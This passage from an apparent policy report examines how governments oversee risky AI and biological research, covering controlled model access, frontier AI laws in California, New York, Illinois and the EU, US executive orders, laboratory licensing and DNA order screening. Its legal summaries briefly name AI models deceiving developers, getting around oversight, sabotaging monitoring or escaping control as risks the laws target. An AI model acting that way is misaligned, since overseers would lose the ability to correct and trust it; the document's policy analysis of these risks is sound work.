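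A law that limited the release of a narrow class of biological models, with clear criteria and a quick hearing before a judge, would therefore have a better chance of surviving a court challenge than the rules in *Bernstein* did. It would still be vulnerable if it also banned papers on the methods.

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Before *Bernstein*, cryptographers had tried a system without legal force. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods. Until then, the field had belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned that open publication could harm national security and raised the possibility of new legal controls.

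The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought researchers and NSA officials together to find a compromise. In 1981 their study group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would promptly tell authors whether it objected and, as far as secrecy allowed, why. If the two sides disagreed, a small advisory committee could give its opinion. Authors could decline the review or ignore the result.

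One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had received a patent secrecy order in 1978, and he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research without a good enough reason.

Some researchers submitted papers to the NSA, which seems to have objected to few of them. Submitting a paper took little time and made a compulsory system less likely. It also gave the agency early notice of new work.

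The voluntary review system faded as the field grew beyond the small community that had agreed to it. Researchers abroad had no reason to send their papers to the NSA, and banks and software companies increasingly needed good encryption. The NSA's requests could also fail even when a company complied. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. By the 1990s the government was relying on export licences instead, which led to Bernstein's lawsuit.

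AI developers now have similar reasons to cooperate with voluntary reviews, including the hope of avoiding stricter rules. But the NSA had a conflict of interest, because weak public encryption made its own spying easier. An agency that tests AI models for hacking ability could have a similar conflict. Because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, they are easier to bring into a voluntary system than cryptographers were.

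### How controlled access works

In a voluntary review, reviewers ask an author to withhold something from everyone. Under controlled access, the author can still share it with people who have a good reason to use it, but a gatekeeper must decide who qualifies.

The developer of an AI model usually decides who can use it. Anthropic gives access to Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws, and doesn't give them the weights. Anthropic normally chooses the members, but in June a US government order required government approval too. The government allowed more than 100 American organisations and agencies to use Mythos 5 before it lifted the order, according to Mail.ru's *Власти США полностью разблокировали доступ к ИИ-моделям Anthropic*, which cites CNBC.

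Biologists have long restricted access to some data, though mostly to protect privacy. NIH's database of genotypes and phenotypes, dbGaP, lets anyone read summaries of its studies but restricts the records of individual participants. A senior researcher applies for these records with her institution's approval and explains how she will use them. An NIH committee then decides whether her plan fits what the participants consented to.

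Biosecurity researchers have proposed a similar system for hazardous data. Most biological data would stay open, but only vetted scientists could use a small set of especially sensitive results, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread, and they would do so on secure computers. This could make precautions like Evo 2's data exclusion more durable, because outsiders would find it harder to add the missing data back. The system would work mainly for new data, since nobody can withdraw the many viral genomes that are already public.

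The most developed example of controlled access for a single paper is a protein-design study that Microsoft scientists and their colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the study exposed weaknesses that AI creates in the screening of DNA orders and helped to patch them. The full data and code could have helped someone evade the screening, so the researchers withheld the sensitive material from publication and placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva.

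A scientist who wants the material applies to IBBIS with her name, her affiliation and the purpose of her research. Biosecurity experts review the request. If they approve it, she signs an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS holds the material in tiers, from fairly harmless summaries to the most sensitive software, so approval for one tier does not give her access to everything. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material more widely once it is no longer dangerous, and includes a way to transfer the collection to another organisation if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement that authors share their data openly.

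| Scheme | Who applies | Who decides | What the public does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Organisations working on cyber defence | Anthropic, with government approval in June 2026 | The version with fewer safeguards |
| dbGaP | A senior researcher, backed by her institution | An NIH committee | Individual participants' records |
| IBBIS collection | A researcher with a legitimate purpose | IBBIS and its expert reviewers | Sensitive data and code |

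The Mythos arrangement leaves the most power with one company, Anthropic, which made the model, sells access to it and decides who is trustworthy. IBBIS has no product to sell and did not write the study, so it has less reason to refuse a critic access.

### What controlled access costs

Any test of trustworthiness excludes some honest people. An affiliation is easy to check, so a large university's staff will usually pass more easily than an independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country. Nationality is an even cruder test. In June the government partly restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations, although allied countries also have hospitals and power stations to defend. CEPA argues that the suspension as a whole hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

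A government that vets customers can also favour some firms over others. After OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Letting developers choose avoids that problem, but a company could then refuse access to a competitor or a hostile academic and call it a safety decision. Allowing appeals to an outside panel would help in both cases.

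Somebody also has to pay for the checks. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to look after the study's material. A single payment in advance gives the gatekeeper more independence than a yearly grant, which the company could cancel after a decision it disliked. But few university laboratories could afford to endow a gatekeeper for each sensitive paper. If journals begin to expect such arrangements, governments or foundations will probably have to fund a shared service, or only wealthy companies will be able to publish this kind of research.

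Controlled access hinders replication less than secrecy does. An approved scientist can rerun the analysis in the *Science* paper and look for mistakes, but if she disagrees with it, her access agreement may prevent her from showing readers her evidence. Replication is even less secure when scientists use a model through a developer's service, because the developer can change or retire the model. A gatekeeper could reduce these problems by keeping fixed copies, promising not to block results because they are critical, and publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

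All these drawbacks are harder to justify if the restricted ability soon becomes freely available. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the most advanced models on average. That estimate is a year old and measures general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that, just as the Fable controls ended, a Chinese model matched a top American model on important cybersecurity benchmarks.

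If a comparable open model appears three months after a restricted one, and vetting takes one month, an approved defender has only a two-month advantage. That may be enough time to repair many software flaws, but it is far too short to develop and test a vaccine. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 lasted only nine months. Gatekeepers for AI models therefore need to approve defenders quickly, and should review each restriction whenever a comparable open model appears.

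Restrictions on experimental data could stay effective longer than restrictions on models. A rival developer with enough computing power and public data can train a similar model, but to get unreleased laboratory measurements it would have to repeat the experiments or find someone willing to share the results.

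## Laws that place duties on AI developers

A legislature can put duties directly on AI developers, whether or not they take public money. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for the most advanced models. The laws apply to a developer that crosses a threshold, usually the amount of computing used in training. The developer must then publish certain documents and report certain events to officials, and it can be fined if it doesn't.

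These laws apply to the frontier developer in Project E, which is not subject to any funding conditions. They do almost nothing to regulate the biological models in Projects C and D, because legislators designed the laws' triggers for large general-purpose models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

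The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

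Information doesn't count if people can already find it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids the main weakness of assessing marginal risk, which is that each company compares its model with the previous company's.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company explains how it decides which abilities would be dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside testers. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses.

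Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the company in Project E owes no such report while only its own staff use the model. Giving the model to outside evaluators doesn't trigger the duty either. But SB 53 still requires the company's framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

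All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met it. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

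The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching their duties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended the act after passing a stricter version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

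The amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's definitions but is stricter in several places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. They must send summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office can also add reporting requirements without new legislation.

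A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the Act does not let the office refuse a company for having a dangerous model.

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Private research institutes are not exempt, though few could afford to build a model large enough for the law to cover. The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology does nearly the opposite, binding most universities but few companies.

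The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the other two laws. Its main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement.

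Illinois SB 315 requires a developer's safety framework to cover internal use, and it sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft (2026).

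### The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

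Article 2 of the Act has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to try out a system on the public.

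These exemptions are of limited use to a company that both does research and sells models. If its scientists experiment with a model that customers also buy, research is not the model's sole purpose, as the research exemption requires. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, an ordinary AI system also stays under the Act when someone uses it for research. The pre-market exemption is more useful to the company, but it ends when the model goes on sale. The company must then assess risks from the model's development as well as its use, which would be hard without earlier testing.

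The exemptions are least clear for internal deployment. The team in Project E that measures what the unreleased model can do is testing it, but the work of employees who write software with it every day is hard to call research on the model. Recital 97 suggests that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model is essential if it writes the code for a product. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission or a court has decided this.

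The duty to notify is also hard to reconcile with the pre-market exemption, because a developer usually knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations well before there is a product to sell. The exemption mostly delays oversight of models that the company eventually releases, but the Act might never apply to a model that the company keeps in-house.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
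|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Revenue trigger for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Internal deployment | Framework and confidential summaries | Framework and confidential summaries | Framework | Unclear before release |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
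| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Federal reporting and testing

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

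*Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, sets out a voluntary process for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

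The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. Trump withdrew that draft over concerns that such a long review would weaken American companies against Chinese ones.

The order could bring an unreleased model like Project E's to the government's attention, which most product rules can't do. But the company decides whether to take part, and the test covers only hacking, not the company's findings on biology. The section on model testing also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That limit doesn't apply to officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

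Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests, and they did not cover other frontier companies.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but that claim would not punish the unsafe research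 itself.

### Congress and the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models and none overriding state AI laws. A federal statute can override (pre-empt) state law, but a presidential order alone can't. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists other ways the administration has put pressure on states. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, a condition meant to discourage states from regulating private companies.

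The pressure may have had some effect in Utah. A bill there with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois passed its law despite the administration's opposition.

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the areas the three state laws cover.

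Trahan has since proposed letting more protective state laws survive, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". Illinois could then probably keep its audits, though someone would have to decide whether a state rule is more protective than a different federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her revised version would also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people, and to have it audited. This would address Project E's experiments on ways to train the model's successor. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

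Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto what they pass. At a debate on 1 December, a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Projects C, D and E under these laws

Project C's genome model is much like Evo 2. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, which gives an estimate of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about 2% of the American threshold and 22% of the European one.

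Such a model might fall outside the state laws even if it were trained with more computing. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks and be "designed for generality of output". A genome model could arguably meet the first two conditions, since its training data cover every domain of life and biologists use it for many purposes, but it may not meet the third because it outputs only DNA. The EU Act's rules for models also cover only general-purpose ones. Its annex on designating models lists biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider, but the Commission would first have to conclude that a model that outputs only DNA is general-purpose.

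Only the 2023 executive order, since revoked, had a reporting threshold that Evo 2 would have met. The order set the threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, and Evo 2's training used about 22 times that many. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Even under the order, the institute might not have had to report the model, because the order referred to companies and the institute is a nonprofit.

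The start-up in Project D is further from triggering any of these laws, because its protein model is narrow and probably much cheaper to train, and the company has little or no revenue. None of the laws would require it to tell anyone that the model exists, let alone what it can do. California's legislators recognised part of this gap in SB 53, where they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

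All three state laws cover Project E if its developer earns more than $500 million a year and has the necessary connection with each state. The developer must then publish a framework, follow it, and send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California and New York. In 2028 an auditor will start checking the developer's compliance with the Illinois law.

The duty to send summaries covers only catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use", such as a model that sabotages the company's own monitoring. The team in Project E is studying how much the model could help an outsider make a weapon or break into computers, which is mainly a risk from release. The company could reasonably read the state laws as letting it keep those results private until it deploys the model. If it does, officials might miss the early warning that coordinated disclosure is meant to give them.

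The revenue trigger leaves another gap. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above 10²⁶ operations and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the law would not require a framework or internal-use summaries from it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would close this gap if it follows the company's June 2026 policy framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the aim is to oversee research, a threshold based on research spending makes more sense than one based on revenue.

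### Oversight without publication

The internal-use summaries are a test of whether a government can oversee research that the public never sees. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests and limit which officials may read them. A company can therefore describe a serious weakness without revealing it to criminals or competitors, so it has less reason to leave the weakness out.

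Whether this amounts to oversight depends on what officials do with the summaries. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but does not require it to review the summaries. Nor does it empower the office to demand the underlying tests or stop the company from using the model. The clause that expressly lets the office forward incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries. New York's office may forward both, and should consider sending them to the attorney general. A New York official who lacks the expertise to judge a biological risk could therefore pass the summary to someone who has it.

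Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain staff for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. It covers those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher who thinks a summary is misleading can report it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that such employees had no specific legal protection, a gap SB 53 partly fills. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

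Other researchers can't use confidential reports to replicate a test, and other developers learn of a shared fault from them only if officials pass on the warning. California's annual public report will contain only anonymised totals on incidents. New York's may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could describe a common fault without naming the company. For Project E, confidential reporting is still much better than no reporting, if the office hires people who can understand the reports.

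### Small and open developers

Companies often object that AI laws burden small firms, which can't afford a compliance department. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the December debate that inconsistent state rules would cost smaller businesses the most, and that some might leave states where compliance was too difficult. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how much they gain from it. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern frontier models.

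The objection is weak against the three frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm that builds an application on someone else's model has no duties under the RAISE Act. A start-up that fine-tunes a very large open model should also have no duties. The law counts the computation used in the original training toward the fine-tuned model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

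Developers of open models have a better complaint, because the same framework is harder to write when they can't add a filter or monitor users after release. But the state laws don't ban open weights, and a developer that can't withdraw a model has more reason to assess it before release. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Thresholds that age

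A computing threshold is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which is what legislators care about. If better methods halve the computing needed for a certain ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A model with that ability would then be just as dangerous but use only an eighth of the computing set by the state threshold.

California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend that the legislature change them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law. Legislators could also set separate triggers for different kinds of model, as the 2023 order did for biology. Many biological models would fall below even the 10²³ trigger, and some take only about a day to train on one chip.

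A capability trigger like the one in Executive Order 14409 stays useful longer than a compute threshold because it measures the danger more directly, but a developer may not know whether the rules apply until it has built the model. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A developer can apply a compute threshold before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because several leading companies no longer disclose how much compute they use. Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark at all. A sensible law might use compute to decide who must run tests, and the results to decide who has further duties.

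### Paperwork and real risk

The harshest critics of these laws say companies will produce documents without becoming safer. Each large developer writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds, and the state penalises it for breaking its promises, so a company could benefit from promising little. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must give their reasons and keep the full version for five years.

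The laws limit how far a company can exploit this. The company's framework must cover a fixed list of subjects, and the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Because the frameworks are public, competitors, journalists and employees can compare a weak one with a stronger one.

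Audits should help, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from disclosure to third-party verification. During the debate over the bill, State Senator John Curran complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators then added rules on who may conduct an audit and what it should include. The trade group TechNet still objected that, without national standards, auditors would make highly subjective judgments. Schruers likewise wants legislators to define what an audit measures, perhaps with help from international standards bodies.

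An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework may miss that the framework itself is poor. The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, says legislators there are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest. A state could assign auditors itself and charge the companies, much as New York plans to charge companies for its new office.

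What happens after an auditor finds a problem also matters. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Fines under the state laws are small for the largest developers. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be about $300 million.

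Anthropic's draft bill would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an interest in these limits, having lost access to its own products under a Commerce letter in June. But the bill would at least require a judge to hear evidence and apply a published standard before stopping a company's research.

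## Rules that apply whoever pays: licensing laboratories and screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to turn a design from a biological AI model into a working virus needs a laboratory and, usually, made-to-order DNA. A government can license the laboratory or require checks on the DNA order, whoever pays for the research.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Section 5 gave the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. The strategy also had to bring DNA screening to privately funded laboratories. If officials needed new legal powers, they had to send the president a legislative proposal by the same deadline, 1 November 2025.

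It is unconfirmed whether OSTP completed the strategy or the proposal. A footnote in the July 2026 policy suggests that the main decisions were still open more than eight months after the deadline. The US Government accepts in the footnote that stopping all DGOF research will take a statute, and promises that an interagency working group will explore regulatory, legislative and other options, including for privately funded work. The footnote doesn't name the group's members, set a deadline or require a public report. In September 2026 two House committee chairs asked three science agencies what statutory changes they needed to protect biosecurity, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

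The order also called for a public source of information on DGOF research, including privately funded projects as far as the law allows. Under the July policy, however, the federal review panel will publish only its recommendations on federal funding each year, and universities' reports on privately funded projects will go only to the government.

Some people in the industry had expected much more. In *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025), Advarra predicted draft guidance by the end of 2025 and saw strong evidence that full biosafety oversight was coming to privately financed laboratories. Advarra sells biosafety reviews, so it would have gained customers from that oversight. The two main policies that followed, on dangerous research in July 2026 and on DNA orders that November, both rely on federal money for enforcement.

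### Licensing laboratories

Under a licensing law, nobody may carry out a certain activity without permission. The Federal Select Agent Program works this way for several dozen dangerous agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

Congress greatly strengthened the programme after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, causing 22 infections and five deaths. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the health or agriculture department, appoint a responsible official and accept inspections. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Certain experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime, even for a company that has never received federal funding.

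The programme's weakness is that it covers only the agents on its list. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse, where a private company was keeping laboratory mice and biological samples. The labels named at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite. Federal inspectors found no select agents, so the company had not needed to register under the programme.

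Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers far more laboratories. Parliament passed it in 2009, and its full licensing system began in December 2015. Anyone who works with a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, and private companies need the same licence as universities. Risk Group 2 includes common causes of food poisoning such as *Salmonella*, while Risk Group 4 includes Ebola.

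An applicant who intends to do research must give the agency a plan for managing biosafety and dual-use risks. Licence holders must notify the agency before they try to make a pathogen more virulent, easier to spread or more resistant to treatment or prevention. The agency can inspect a laboratory, and it can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. Breaking the law can lead to fines and, in serious cases, prison.

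The Canadian Act also covers pathogens that its schedules don't name, if they fit the definition of Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. This makes the Act better suited than the American list to new organisms.

| AI-led work | US Select Agent Program | Canadian Act |
|---|---|---|
| Project B, using a listed virus | Registration, background checks and inspections | Licence, and notice of certain experiments |
| Project B, using an unlisted human virus | Not covered | Licence, and notice of certain experiments |
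| Building a new AI-designed virus that infects people | Covered only if it counts as a form of a listed agent | Licence, if it fits a risk group |
| Building AI-designed viruses that infect only harmless bacteria | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training and releasing Project C's genome model | Not covered | Not covered |

The Canadian rule still requires somebody to judge how dangerous a new virus is before anyone has grown it. A laboratory might, in good faith, put an AI-designed virus in too low a risk group. The Act also covers only the toxins it lists, and a protein model might design one that isn't on the list.

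Licensing depends on the material in the laboratory, not on how much AI is involved. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the ingredient cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. Neither licensing system would normally cover such work if the protein was harmless. That seems right for this experiment, but the same laboratory could later work on something dangerous, and regulators would then depend on its operator to apply for a licence.

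Licensing interferes very little with open science, since a licensed team can publish its methods and results as usual. The main burden is paperwork. If the United States copied the Canadian system, many laboratories that study ordinary infections would need a licence, although one licence could cover a whole university. Project B could still go ahead in Canada if the agency was satisfied with the laboratory's precautions.

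### How a supplier screens an order

Most researchers buy DNA by uploading a sequence to a specialist supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002, scientists built the polio virus from synthetic DNA, which drew attention to the danger of selling such DNA without checks. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then developed screening software and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Leading suppliers had already formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

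Nucleic acid synthesis screening has four parts:

1. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A specialist usually examines close matches, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.
2. The supplier checks the customer's identity and institution. If the order contains a sequence of concern, it also asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.
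3. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities.
4. The supplier keeps a record of the customer and the sequence, so that investigators can trace the DNA if someone misuses it.

Suppose the university team in Project B orders DNA for its altered virus. The software flags the sequence, so the supplier checks who is ordering it. The supplier finds that the team works in an established virology laboratory with a suitable facility and has a scientific reason for the order, so it sends the DNA. If someone with no laboratory and no explanation orders the same sequence, the supplier refuses.

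Screening therefore works much better against an impostor than against a qualified scientist with a reckless plan, because the supplier checks whether the customer is legitimate but not whether the experiment's benefits justify its risks. A country that screened every order perfectly would still need another way to review Project B.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms in detail. Organisations that receive federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

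To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, using a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

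NIST has the largest task. It must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test whether screeners and suppliers catch dangerous orders. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

The 2024 framework would already have shortened the stretches of DNA being checked from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide. The new policy adopts the same 50-nucleotide threshold but phases in its requirements over 340 days, so they won't apply in full until October 2027.

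| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that screening works | Mostly the supplier's own statement | Testing by NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on their sale | Checks on their sale and on each job |
| Buyers who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | Recipients of federal life-science money |

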